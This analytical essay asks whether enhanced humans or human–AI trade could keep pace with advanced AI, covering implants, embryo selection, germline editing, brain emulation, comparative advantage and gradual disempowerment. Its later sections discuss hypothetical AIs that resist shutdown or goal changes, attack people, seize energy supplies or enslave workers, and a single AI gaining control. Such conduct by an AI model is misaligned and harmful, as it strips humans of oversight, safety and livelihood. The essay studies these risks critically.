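Yudkowsky and Soares compare enhanced people to cyborg horses. With enough technology, somebody could build a part-mechanical horse as fast as a racing car, but nobody could have built one by 1908, when the Model T went on sale, even with a head start of two to twenty years. Cars were easier to improve. An AI can likewise get more hardware or a new design, while an enhanced person still has a brain that engineers barely understand. Yudkowsky and Soares add that research on how the brain stores knowledge might help AI developers before it helped anyone upgrade a human.

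Shulman thinks enhancement could keep people level with advanced AI for a few weeks or months at most, which fits the second formula. After that, a person and machine working together would effectively be an AI system. If the two contribute equally at first, and the AI's contribution doubles every three months, the person supplies less than half a per cent of the total after two years. The pair might keep up with other AIs, but the AI would keep up just as well alone.

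In *The Case for Cyborgs*, Albrecht (2024) made the early argument that augmented people were a better route to superintelligence than language models, which Albrecht expected to plateau soon. AI has since advanced too far for this argument to work.

A defender can reply that the human in a hybrid could contribute a tiny part of its intelligence and still choose its goals, just as a rider adds little to a horse's strength but decides where it goes. Directing the hybrid may need very little bandwidth. Ten bits are enough to choose among 1,024 options, and a short instruction can convey a great deal to a listener who shares the speaker's background.

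This is the best version of Musk's comparison with the limbic system, but it depends on an AI that describes the options honestly and carries out the person's choice. Shulman makes the same point about communication, arguing that an aligned AI will understand ordinary speech very well, while giving an untrusted AI access to people's brains would be dangerous. Implants won't make an AI aligned, and people hardly need them to communicate with one that already is.

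People might also need to keep up for only a short time. In that case, an extra three months could be valuable if people spent them on the right problem, but today's implants offer healthy researchers no such gain. Shulman thinks enhancement could be useful if it came early enough and on a large enough scale to improve the first decisions about advanced AI, such as how to align it. Interfaces might also have uses that don't require speed. For example, US and Chinese leaders might use them to prove to each other that they were telling the truth about an AI treaty.

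Automated competitors have bottlenecks too. If experiments and chip production take 5 per cent of a project's original time, and nobody can speed them up, then full automation can make the project at most 20 times as fast as before. A project that also leaves a tenth of the work to people can be about 7 times as fast, and tripling those people's speed raises this to 12 times. The enhanced team is then 60 per cent as fast as its fully automated rival, instead of falling ever further behind. Enhancement helps in this way only while the physical bottlenecks last, and AI developers have a strong incentive to remove them.

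People also differ from the cyborg horse in that they can still slow AI down, while horses had no say in whether anybody built cars. By the second formula, if AI took ten years to double in ability instead of three months, doubling human ability would give people ten more years. Partly for this reason, Yudkowsky and Soares support enhancing people, but as an addition to halting AI research, not a substitute for it. Slower AI would also leave time for enhancement methods that take decades to work.

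## Genetic enhancement and brain emulation

Implants and human–AI teams start from an adult brain. Genetic methods act before the brain develops, so they could change it much more, but the people they benefit have to grow up first. Whole brain emulation would copy an adult's brain into a computer, where the copy could in principle think at machine speed.

### How embryo selection works

Thousands of genetic variants affect people's scores on intelligence tests, almost all of them very slightly. Researchers estimate these effects by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. They can then add up the variants in someone's DNA, weighting each by its estimated effect, to get a polygenic score that predicts part of the variation in IQ.

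In IVF (in vitro fertilisation), a clinic fertilises several eggs outside the body. It can take a few cells from each embryo, read their DNA and transfer the embryo with the highest score to the womb. The expected gain in IQ points, compared with choosing an embryo at random, is

15 × r × k(n) / √2

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and r is the correlation between the score and IQ, so r² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score predicts. The √2 is there because embryos from the same parents have only half of the population's genetic variance. The last term, k(n), is the average number of standard deviations by which the highest of n random draws from a normal distribution exceeds the mean. It is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 3.24 for a thousand.

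| Share of IQ variation predicted | 5 embryos | 10 embryos | 100 embryos | 1,000 embryos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 7.7 |
| 14% | 4.6 | 6.1 | 10.0 | 12.9 |
| 33% | 7.1 | 9.4 | 15.3 | 19.8 |
| 50% | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 | 24.3 |

Increasing the number of embryos from 10 to 1,000 about doubles the gain from selecting among them, and so does using a genetic score that predicts four times as much of the variation. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) reports that a typical IVF cycle yields only about five testable embryos, so better scores are the more realistic route.

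### Estimates and company claims

The best-known estimate, in the bottom row, comes from Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (2014). They assumed that predicted IQ varied among a couple's embryos with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, and found that choosing the best of ten would gain 11.5 points. No genetic score at the time predicted IQ nearly that accurately. Shulman and Bostrom expected selection on its own to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years. Gwern Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* later put the upper bound on this gain at 9 points, based on evidence that common genetic variants could explain a third of the variation in test results. A blog post about the 2014 paper, *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), predicted that researchers would identify the relevant genes within five to ten years.

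Karavani and colleagues used real genomes and the genetic scores available in 2019. They combined the DNA of pairs of people on a computer to simulate ten embryos per couple. Their score predicted about 4 per cent of the variation in IQ, and choosing the embryo with the highest score gained about 3 points. They also studied 28 large families with adult children. In most of these families, the child with the highest score for height was not the tallest.

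The outcome for any one child is very uncertain. In one of Karavani and colleagues' examples, a much better score raises the expected IQ of the chosen child from 100 to 106, but the child still has about a one-in-four chance of ending up below 100.

In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev estimates the most any score of this kind could achieve. A large study of siblings found that common variants explain 14 per cent of the variation in IQ within families, which limits the gain from choosing among ten embryos to about 6 points. Gusev adds that when people retake an IQ test after a month, their results differ by 8 points on average. This comparison makes the gain sound smaller than it is, because retest differences average out over many tests, while a real gain would remain.

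Companies now claim larger gains. Scott Alexander's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* (2025) describes the launch of Herasight, which said its predictor would add about 6 IQ points when parents chose among five embryos. By the formula above, a gain of that size requires a score that predicts about 24 per cent of the variation, well over Gusev's ceiling. The two figures may be closer than they look, because short tests measure intelligence imprecisely. If only 60 per cent of the variation in test results reflects lasting differences in ability, a score that predicts 14 per cent of the variation in results predicts 23 per cent of the variation in ability.

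Alex Young, a geneticist whom all sides cite on the weaknesses of polygenic scores, worked with Herasight and endorses its research, which reassures Alexander. His work with the company makes Young well informed but not independent, and Alexander also discloses a conflict of interest.

Nucleus Genomics also sells predictions of embryos' intelligence, height and eye colour (CBS News, *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*, 2026). The company's model projects a 14.3-point difference among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. This is probably the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring embryos, which would require a score that predicted only 19 per cent of the variation in IQ. An equal gain over a random embryo would require 77 per cent, which is hardly plausible. If the figure is the gap between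 highest and lowest, parents who chose the highest-scoring embryo would gain about 7 points over a random choice. Gusev objects to comparisons with the lowest-scoring embryo because the real alternative is a random choice.

The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (2026) calls polygenic screening of embryos for disease unproven and doesn't recommend it for clinical use. It considers selection for intelligence outside reproductive medicine. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) describes scientists as divided. Nobody has followed selected embryos to adulthood, because Genomic Prediction announced the first baby chosen by polygenic score only in 2021. Tests on adult siblings are the best substitute. Herasight has accused Genomic Prediction of reporting how well its scores compare people from different families, which exaggerates how well they would compare embryos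 from one couple.

Even if Herasight's figure is right, society would change little at first. IVF accounts for 2 to 3 per cent of American births, so if all those children gained six IQ points, their generation's average would rise by about 0.15 points. The effect would be larger at the top of the range, where six extra points would make an IQ above 160 about five times as common among the selected children and about 10 per cent more common in the whole generation.

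### Prediction and causation

A score can predict IQ partly through variants that don't cause higher IQ. Some may be more common in families that were already well off, while others may affect how parents behave and so the home a child grows up in. Neither kind helps a couple choose between their own embryos. Comparing siblings removes most of this confounding, but Gusev describes an unexplained result from UK Biobank, a large health study. Variants associated with higher cognitive ability in their carriers tended to be associated with lower ability in children when only the parents carried them. Gusev suspects an unidentified source of confounding.

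Selection can also have unintended effects on other traits. Gusev calculates that choosing the best of ten embryos for expected education could raise the risk of bipolar disorder by a factor of about 1.4. Alexander replies that the same correlations apply to children who are naturally clever, and parents are delighted to have them, so parents have no more reason to worry about choosing such a child. This is a good answer for small gains within a family's natural range, but a weaker one for the far larger changes some people hope for, because nobody has observed how these traits are related that far outside the normal range.

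Editing requires more causal knowledge than selection does. People inherit DNA in long stretches, so a variant that has no effect on IQ can still predict it if it is usually inherited with a variant that does affect IQ. Selecting an embryo with the non-causal variant will probably select the causal one too, but editing only the non-causal variant would not change IQ.

### Editing and repeated selection in cells

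Germline engineering changes the DNA of embryos, or of the eggs, sperm or other cells that give rise to them, so the child has the change in every cell and can pass it on. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen considers this the approach that will work. The goal is to create many people whose intelligence is seven standard deviations above the mean, a level that one person in a trillion would reach naturally, in the hope that they could work out how to make advanced AI safe.

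Advocates expect such large gains because no one has ever had more than modestly above the average number of favourable variants. Suppose 10,000 variants affect intelligence equally, and the favourable version of each is as common as the unfavourable one. People have two copies of each, so the average person has 10,000 favourable copies out of 20,000, with a standard deviation of about 71. Someone ten standard deviations above the mean would have about 10,700, still little more than half.

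Benson-Tilsen calculates how much IQ would rise if an existing genetic score, which explains about 12 per cent of the variation in IQ, were raised by ten standard deviations. The score's correlation with IQ is about a third, so IQ would rise by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. Choosing the best of ten embryos raises the score by only 1.1 standard deviations.

In the example, direct editing would take about 700 changes, each at a known causal variant. If each edit had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing serious damage, about half of the edited cells would be seriously damaged. Researchers would therefore have to edit cells that multiply in a dish, check their DNA and keep the undamaged ones.

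Repeated selection could achieve a similar gain without edits. Shulman described one form in 2009, according to *Iterated embryo selection*. Researchers would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm within about six months, and combine these to make the next embryos. Several generations would take a few years. Shulman and Bostrom thought five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten could add as many as 65 IQ points with their idealised predictor. The main obstacle is making eggs and sperm from human stem cells. The process would also need many donors to limit inbreeding, so the children would be less closely related to the parents who raised them.

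Benson-Tilsen describes a version that doesn't need an embryo in every round. When the body makes eggs and sperm, a type of cell division called meiosis shuffles a person's two sets of chromosomes and gives each new cell one set. If researchers could trigger meiosis in cells that kept growing in culture, they could select the cells with the best chromosomes, fuse them in pairs and repeat. Benson-Tilsen estimates that this technique, if developed, could raise the score by more than ten standard deviations in a few months for roughly $100,000.

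A cell with the desired DNA might still not develop into a healthy child. Chemical marks on DNA help determine which genes are active, and an embryo needs the particular patterns found in eggs and sperm. Cells grown in a dish lack these patterns. Benson-Tilsen identifies restoring them as the main bottleneck, and nobody fully understands how to do it. Mistakes could cause failed pregnancies or lifelong illness, so researchers would need long animal studies before trying the method in people.

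Evolution is another reason for caution, because if a simple change made people much cleverer without drawbacks, natural selection would probably have spread it already. Benson-Tilsen accepts this constraint but thinks there are ways around it. For example, a brain that needs more food was a serious handicap for most of human history but is a minor one today. The 50-point estimate is also uncertain because it assumes that the effects of variants keep adding up far beyond the range in which anyone has measured them.

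Enhancement also raises ethical objections. The child can't consent, and a failed experiment would affect their whole life. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, argues that even today's screening pressures parents to make their children compete from the first moments of life. In *Optimized Offspring*, D'Agostino (2026) notes that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford. Ancestry also matters, because most of the genetic data come from people of European descent. By Herasight's figures, which Alexander reports, choosing among five embryos reduces the risk of diabetes by 47 per cent for a European family and 29 per cent for an African one. Such unequal enhancement might help some people keep pace with AI but leave most of humanity behind.

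### Why editing adults would do less

Editing adults' genes would avoid the wait for children to grow up. But Shulman points out that much of the variation in ability comes from genes that act in early brain development, which adults have already completed. Editing tools would also have to get into the brain and reach billions of cells. They would miss many and damage the DNA of others.

Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit is a gain of two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. That would still be a very large gain, but the enhanced adults would need time to master a new field. A reply under Benson-Tilsen's survey suggests about ten years.

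### When enhanced children could begin research

A child conceived in 2027 who finished a doctorate at 27 would begin research in about 2055. A prodigy who started at 18 could begin around 2046. These dates assume embryo selection, the only one of these genetic methods that parents can use now, which offers a gain of perhaps six points. If germline engineering became safe in 2037, the first researchers born through it would start about ten years later than these dates. AI may speed up the laboratory work, but it can do little to shorten childhood.

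Most forecasts have AI matching top researchers earlier than that. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Ege Erdil, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published the same month, gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

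The Forecasting Research Institute reported later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). It asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens by 2100. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction. AI could match the best AI researchers before reaching this milestone, because the milestone covers so many occupations. The panel also answered in April and May, before most of the year's breakthroughs in mathematics.

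If Patel is right, the child conceived in 2027 will start work about 27 years after AI matches the best AI researchers. The gap is 15 years using Erdil's median and five to eight years using the panel's. A median leaves an even chance that AI reaches that level later, so some of these children might start work in time. Shulman therefore thinks genetic engineering matters only for people betting that AI will take a long time.

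Benson-Tilsen thinks there is probably enough time for a generation of genetically enhanced children to grow up. Even then, a one-time gain would keep them level with AI for only months if AI kept improving at its recent pace. Yudkowsky and Soares stress in *Why would making humans smarter help?* that AI development would have to stop first.

### Scanning, modelling and simulating a brain

A whole brain emulation would start with an adult's memories and skills, so it would not have to grow up first. To make one, scientists would preserve a brain, cut it into very thin slices and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software would trace the nerve cells from slice to slice and find the synapses that connect them. This wiring diagram would leave out much of what determines how the brain works, including how strongly each synapse acts and how it changes with learning. Scientists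 would have to infer these properties from the images or from experiments on living tissue, then simulate all the cells and connect the simulation to a real or virtual body.

In small animals, brain mapping is well ahead of emulation. Biologists published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, with its 302 nerve cells, in 1986, but no simulation yet reproduces everything the worm does. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues, 2024) maps the 139,255 nerve cells in a fruit fly's brain. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Philip Shiu and colleagues, 2024) simulates most of them, using one simple rule for every cell. The model correctly predicted many of the cells involved in feeding and in cleaning the antennae. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected this kind of model to a simulated fly body that walked, groomed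 and fed, though existing software handled the details of its movements. The connections in Shiu's model are fixed, so the simulated fly can't learn.

A human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells, roughly 600,000 times as many as the fly's. Between the worm and the fly, the number of cells in the largest complete map doubled about every four years. At that rate, the first complete human map would arrive around 2107. Two maps are a poor basis for a trend, though, and AI could greatly speed up the work. A reader of Benson-Tilsen's survey cited a prediction market that gave brain emulation a 48 per cent chance by 2039. Another reader replied that such markets are weak evidence about distant events, because traders prefer bets that pay out soon.

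Understanding how nerve cells work may be harder than mapping the brain. Benson-Tilsen says scientists have some understanding of what happens in a nerve cell within a second, but that thinking also depends on processes that take more than five seconds, about which they know little. An emulation that got these slower processes wrong might behave like the original for a moment and then fail to form a memory or finish a thought. Researchers would have to fill the gaps by trial and error, which Benson-Tilsen fears could produce a human-like mind with distorted values.

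Partial success could also be dangerous. Shulman worries that researchers would understand some parts of the brain, such as the algorithms its cortex uses, before they could emulate a particular person. AI developers could use those algorithms immediately. This is somewhat less of a concern than when Shulman wrote in 2023, because AI has since advanced very quickly without this knowledge. But people still learn many things from far fewer examples than AI systems need, so discovering how the brain does this could speed up AI.

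Shulman thinks emulation is more promising as a project for early advanced AI, which could do much of the research. Emulations could go further than any other enhanced humans, because people could speed them up, copy them and gradually improve them into superintelligent minds. But in that case advanced AI would arrive first, and people would have to trust it before they could catch up with it.

### Whether an emulation is a human keeping pace

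In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson describes an economy run by emulations, or "ems". Most are copies of a few hundred very productive people, and a typical em thinks about a thousand times as fast as a human. Because employers can copy workers cheaply, wages fall to roughly the cost of running an em. The economy doubles every month or so, and biological humans who have investments live on them.

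Hanson treats ems as recognisably human. They remember human lives, form friendships and worry about their work. An exact copy that runs faster has a strong claim to be a human who has kept pace with machines. But if employers copied 800 of the world's eight billion people, only one person in ten million would have an emulation. Everyone else would be in much the same position as if AI had taken over the work, except that ems would probably have more sympathy for them than AI would.

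Ems could also change quickly. An em running at a thousand times human speed would experience a century in about five weeks. Employers would keep copying the versions that worked hardest, and programmers would try small changes to make them more productive. Even if each change left the person much the same, thousands of them might leave little of the original except some memories. There is no obvious point at which such a mind would stop being human, and competition would reward further changes even after it had.

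Running emulations fast would also be expensive. In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that a fairly simple simulation of every nerve cell in a human brain would take about 10¹⁸ calculations a second. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵, so one emulation would need about a thousand chips to think at human speed and a million to think a thousand times as fast. An AI that doesn't imitate nerve cells might do the same work with far fewer chips, and employers would then choose an emulation only if it offered something the AI lacked.

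## Whether being useful to AI systems would protect people

People who can't keep pace with AI might still be worth trading with. The hope that this would protect them rests on three premises:

1. People, perhaps enhanced, can do something that AI systems want done.
2. Paying them costs an AI less than replacing or conquering them.
3. An AI that gains from this trade therefore has a reason to leave people secure.

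Some writers defend only part of this. The economist Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that people could keep good jobs even if AI became better at everything. His reason, also given in an Econlib article, is that people are short of time while AI is short of computing power. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) goes further, arguing that trade would give AIs a reason to keep the peace. None of these arguments requires human enhancement, which would only give people more to sell.

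### How the worse producer gains from trade

Suppose an AI can make 1,000 units of A or 100 units of B in an hour, and a person can make 2 of A or 1 of B. The AI is better at both. But the AI gives up 10 A for each B it makes, while the person gives up only 2, so the person has a comparative advantage in B. If the person trades the AI one B for 5 A, both gain. The person gets 5 A for an hour in which they could have made 2, and the AI gives up 5 A for a B instead of 10.

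Trading one B for anything between 2 and 10 A leaves both the AI and the person better off. If the AI becomes ten times as good at both tasks, this range stays the same. If it becomes five times as good at A alone, it gives up 50 A for each B it produces, and the person could earn up to 50 A an hour without getting better at the job.

Smith's optimism rests on this last case. In his example, a unit of computing power produces $1,000 of value by seeing a patient or $2,000 by doing engineering. A human doctor produces only $200 in the same appointment but keeps the job, because the computing power is worth more in engineering. This result depends on chips staying scarce. If the computing power for one appointment cost only $700, a patient who paid for it would still come out $300 ahead, compared with $200 from seeing the human for free. Smith replies that a richer society keeps finding more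 valuable uses for AI, so its time never becomes cheap.

### When trade doesn't pay for a living

Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that anyone can live on what they earn. The person in the first example can't earn more than 10 A an hour, because above that price the AI would make B itself. If food and shelter cost 12 A for every hour worked, the person starves despite having a comparative advantage. This maximum also falls if the AI improves mainly at the work people do. If it learns to make 400 B in an hour but can still make only 1,000 A in that time, it gives up only 2.5 A for each B.

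The gains also have to outweigh the time and effort of trading. Together, the AI and the person gain 8 A from an hour of the person's work, and the AI could make 8 A in 29 seconds. If explaining the task and checking the result takes the AI longer than that, it should do the job itself. Benzell and Fradkin discuss a common comparison of AI and people to people and ants in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* Ants could do useful jobs for people, but nobody can give them instructions or make an agreement with them.

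People and AI also compete for resources. Suppose the AI pays people in energy. In an eight-hour day a person makes 8 units of B, which the AI could make in 4.8 minutes. Hiring the person is worthwhile only if the energy they live on for a day would run the AI for less than 4.8 minutes. If engineers make the AI ten times as fast at both tasks on the same energy, the limit drops to about half a minute, even though the person's comparative advantage hasn't changed.

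Salib and Goldstein illustrate the problem using the example of an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers. If it is short of chips, it should hire people to maintain its servers, since people don't need chips to live. But if it is short of energy, it does better to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

Something similar happened to working horses. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about 3 million by 1960. Horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things, and their feed was getting cheaper. But Smith points out that horses also needed urban land for stables and people's time to look after them, and both had become more valuable for other purposes. Unlike horses, people can own land and vote, which protects them whether or not they have a comparative advantage.

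Smith thinks chips are more likely than energy to limit AI, partly because the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. He also expects most governments to step in before people starve. Yet he notes that growing crops for export probably worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s, so markets can take resources from people who need them to live. When he republished the essay in 2026, he described it as an argument for limiting the land and energy that data centres use. Such limits would protect people through political power rather than through their usefulness to AI.

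### What people might earn

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which AI can do every kind of valuable work, given enough computing power, and computing power keeps growing. Some work, such as producing food and energy, has to expand if the economy is to keep growing. AI eventually does all work of this kind, though people may do some of it too. Their wage then approaches

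W = p × c

where p is the value of what a unit of computing power produces, and c is the number of units an AI needs to do the person's job. If an hour on a chip is worth $2 and an AI needs 20 of those hours to replace an hour of a nurse's work, the nurse earns $40 an hour.

Better software doesn't necessarily lower this wage. If it halves the computing power that every task needs, each chip produces twice as much and the nurse still earns $40. The wage falls if software improves faster at nursing than at other work.

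AI may never take over work that the economy can grow without, such as hospitality or live performance. Much of what people do might not be important enough to automate (Fortune, 2026). But this work pays less than the computing power needed to replace it would cost, since otherwise somebody would automate it.

Restrepo concludes that workers' total pay would be at least as high as in an economy without AI. If it weren't, workers could set up a zone without AI and earn their old wages there. He adds that this reasoning "breaks down" if production also needs scarce land or energy, because the zone would have to compete with AI for them. He expects AI to increase the supply of both, and notes that people own these resources, so their combined income would rise even if wages fell. That rise would help only people who own something valuable and whose property is secure.

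Even if total pay rises, workers' share of income falls towards zero. Once the economy's chips can do 99 times as much work as all its workers, wages make up 1 per cent of income. Smith thinks pay could keep rising as society gets richer, but in Restrepo's model the value of a unit of computing power settles at a fixed level, and wages stop growing too.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Suh simulate how wages might change as AI advances. The outcome depends on how complex people's tasks are and how quickly AI learns to do them. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) summarises the results. In one scenario, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI can do everything. With faster progress, the collapse begins in the third year. In another, wages collapse early but later recover because many complex tasks remain beyond AI. Wages could also rise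 again if AI speeds up research, though Korinek and Suh expect fixed resources to limit this eventually. Any recovery would help only people who could support themselves until then.

In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the benefit to workers "much less assured". Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no AI, but real workers start from one that is already partly automated. The owners of AI might also gain enough political power to pay workers less than their work is worth.

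Thompson and colleagues think the transition could be slow, because some tasks need enormous computing power and chips are improving more slowly than they used to. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) says human work could last longer if computing power stopped growing or if some essential physical task remained impossible to automate.

People may also want some things because a human made or did them. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose struggle is part of what spectators pay for. Such jobs could last, but their customers are mostly other people. If people sell performances and haircuts only to one another, they get none of the food or energy that AI-run firms control. The customers would need income from elsewhere, such as shares in those firms or a tax on them. Salib and Goldstein speculate that AIs trained on human writing might prefer people to do certain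 tasks, which would give people something to sell to AIs.

### Trade as a reason for peace

Salib and Goldstein's argument concerns AIs that can plan, have goals that conflict with people's and legally belong to companies. Such an AI can expect its owner to switch it off or change its goals, so it has a reason to resist, and people have a reason to strike first. In each cell of this table, the people's payoff comes before the AI's:

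| | AI attacks | AI holds back |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| People hold back | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

In Salib and Goldstein's model, humans and AIs each do better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to war. A treaty wouldn't help, because after a successful attack nobody would be left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, so that courts could enforce many small exchanges. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 exchanges each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

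In this model, a side that attacks ends up with 5,000 in total, however much it has already earned. A real AI could keep its earnings and attack later, so its choice would depend on how much trade is still to come. If it expects fewer than 1,667 further exchanges, it does better by attacking. It may also value distant gains less. Salib and Goldstein say that allowing for this would generally just raise the number of exchanges needed. But if each exchange is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, which is less than the 5,000 from attacking.

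Fear can cause an attack even when trade is valuable. If the other side attacks, a side that holds back gets nothing, while one that also attacks gets 1,000. If future trade is worth 6,000, holding back is the better choice only when the other side is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. If trade is worth 14,000, that threshold falls to 10 per cent. Trade therefore replaces the prisoner's dilemma with a trust dilemma, like the one Katzke and Futerman describe between states. This is an improvement, and it grows with the value of the trade.

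Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence from human conflicts. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as studies finding the opposite. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But in all these cases both sides were human, and neither could copy itself to do the other's work. The evidence is therefore more relevant to AIs of roughly human ability than to a superintelligence.

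Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails once people have nothing left to sell. They would also deny AIs any right to improve themselves, copy themselves or keep secrets, since a sudden gain in power could make attacking worthwhile again. The proposal also needs courts that can enforce judgments against AIs. No court could enforce one against a singleton, so it would honour a contract only if it wanted to.

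### Useful, safe and free

An AI that needed people's work might still treat them badly. In the first example, the AI pays 5 A for an hour's work. If it can keep a captive alive for 1 A per hour worked, it gains by enslaving the person as long as guarding them costs less than 4 A per hour. Slave owners held people because their work was valuable. Plague made labour scarcer and more valuable in fourteenth-century Europe. Workers in much of the west gained higher wages and more freedom, but landlords in much of the east later bound peasants to the land.

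*Paths to singleton* points out that slavery wastes much of a skilled person's ability. A creative researcher therefore has more protection than somebody who maintains servers, but AI surveillance could make both cheaper to guard. Wealth earned through trade can also make people a target. Salib and Goldstein recall that the Portuguese Inquisition singled out rich Jewish merchants to seize their assets, even though this damaged the country's trade.

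Workers usually get better terms when employers compete for them. If two AIs want the person's B, they may bid the price up to almost 10 A. If there is only one buyer, it can offer just over the 2 A that the person could make alone. If that buyer also controls the land and energy, the person can't work alone and has to accept whatever it offers. A singleton could put everyone in this position, so being useful would protect people least in the outcome that worries supporters of enhancement.

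People can also be safe without being useful. Babies and people too ill to work sell nothing, but in many countries they are fairly safe because others care about them and the law protects them. An AI that cared about people would look after them even if it had no work for them.

Being useful and well fed does not make anyone free, either. Farmers keep more than a billion cattle because the animals are useful, but farmers also decide when each one dies. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues warn in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could become like cattle on an industrial farm, which depend on systems they neither understand nor influence.

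### Whether institutions would still need people

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control without any AI attacking them or suddenly becoming much more capable. They argue that institutions serve people partly because voters and customers demand it, and partly because institutions can't function without people. Governments need workers to tax, officials to carry out decisions, and soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. States built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers. Companies need staff, and they need customers with wages to spend.

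If AI can do the work, fight the wars and generate the tax revenue, governments and companies have less reason to serve people. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which are funded by income such as oil revenue and therefore depend less on their citizens. They expect competition to drive the change, since a company or country that insists on human decisions may lose to one that doesn't.

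People might remain rich while controlling a shrinking share of the economy, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI outbids people for land, energy and raw materials until they struggle to meet basic needs. A government could prevent this by taxing AI and giving everyone an income. But people would then rely for their living on a state that no longer needed them.

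The evidence from oil states is mixed. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that well-established institutions can survive when the state needs less of its citizens' money. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries, police and army. No state has been able to do without its people altogether, so there is no historical example of how such a state would treat them.

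*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Mass unemployment might interrupt that progress if voters who had lost their jobs elected governments that restricted AI. Voters would have to do this while elections still gave them control over the state.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest remedies, including compulsory human oversight of important decisions, taxes on AI revenue, and AI delegates that represent people's interests. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan. The more a rule costs, the more companies gain by evading it, and a country that adopts strict rules alone may fall behind others.

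### Whether enhancement restores the need for people

Enhancement might bring a lasting rise in people's incomes but only postpone their loss of influence, because their bargaining power depends on how much of the economy's work they do. If wages have fallen to 1 per cent of income in Restrepo's model and enhancement then doubles what every worker can do, workers' share rises to almost 2 per cent, but it returns to 1 per cent once the stock of chips has doubled. The gain in bargaining power would last about nine months if the stock keeps doubling at the rate Bogaart and colleagues' figures imply. Workers could keep their higher pay for much longer, because an AI that improves equally at everything doesn't reduce it.

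Some kinds of enhancement would weaken the case for hiring people. Much of that case depends on human brains not running on chips. Brain emulations do, so an AI short of chips would have to give up some of its own computing power to employ one. The same is true, to a lesser extent, of a person whose implant relies on a large AI model.

The number of enhanced people also matters. A government or AI that needs 10,000 enhanced specialists has a reason to look after those 10,000, but their usefulness gives it no reason to look after anyone else.

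Checking AI's work is probably the best candidate for a job that enhanced people could keep. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) disputes Restrepo's account and argues that the cost of human checking limits growth more than the cost of automation does. Without enough checking, AI agents can produce work that looks valuable but does harm. Enhanced people could check more of this work and understand harder cases. But the demand for checking comes from people who want AI to serve human purposes. An AI with other goals would gain nothing from it, so the job would exist only while people had the power to insist on it.

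People could use that power to get protections that don't depend on having work to sell, such as part ownership of chips or legal limits on how much land and energy AI may use. If enhancement delays their loss of influence, it also gives them more time to establish these protections.

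## Whether enhanced people could stop one agent from dominating

The argument that advanced AI leads to a single dominant agent has four premises: that a lead grows, that rivals don't catch up, that the leader gains control, and that the control lasts. To prevent this outcome, human enhancement has to make at least one of these premises false before a leader acts. Enhanced people could try to become a rival power, or they could strengthen everyone's defences or make better decisions about whether and how to build advanced AI.

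### Enhanced people as a rival power

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, who created the blockchain Ethereum, argues that people should merge with AI to keep any one agent from dominating. He distrusts a single world project to build superintelligence, but he also doubts that many separate AIs would keep one another in check. Ethereum's community has tried to stop any one program from running most of the network. The share of the largest, Prysm, fell from above 70 per cent to under 45, but only because people worked together to reduce it. Buterin argues that once AIs are stronger than people, nobody can stop one that pulls ahead. He wants the merger to begin with tools that ask for human feedback at every step, then move to brain-computer interfaces, and eventually to uploaded minds.

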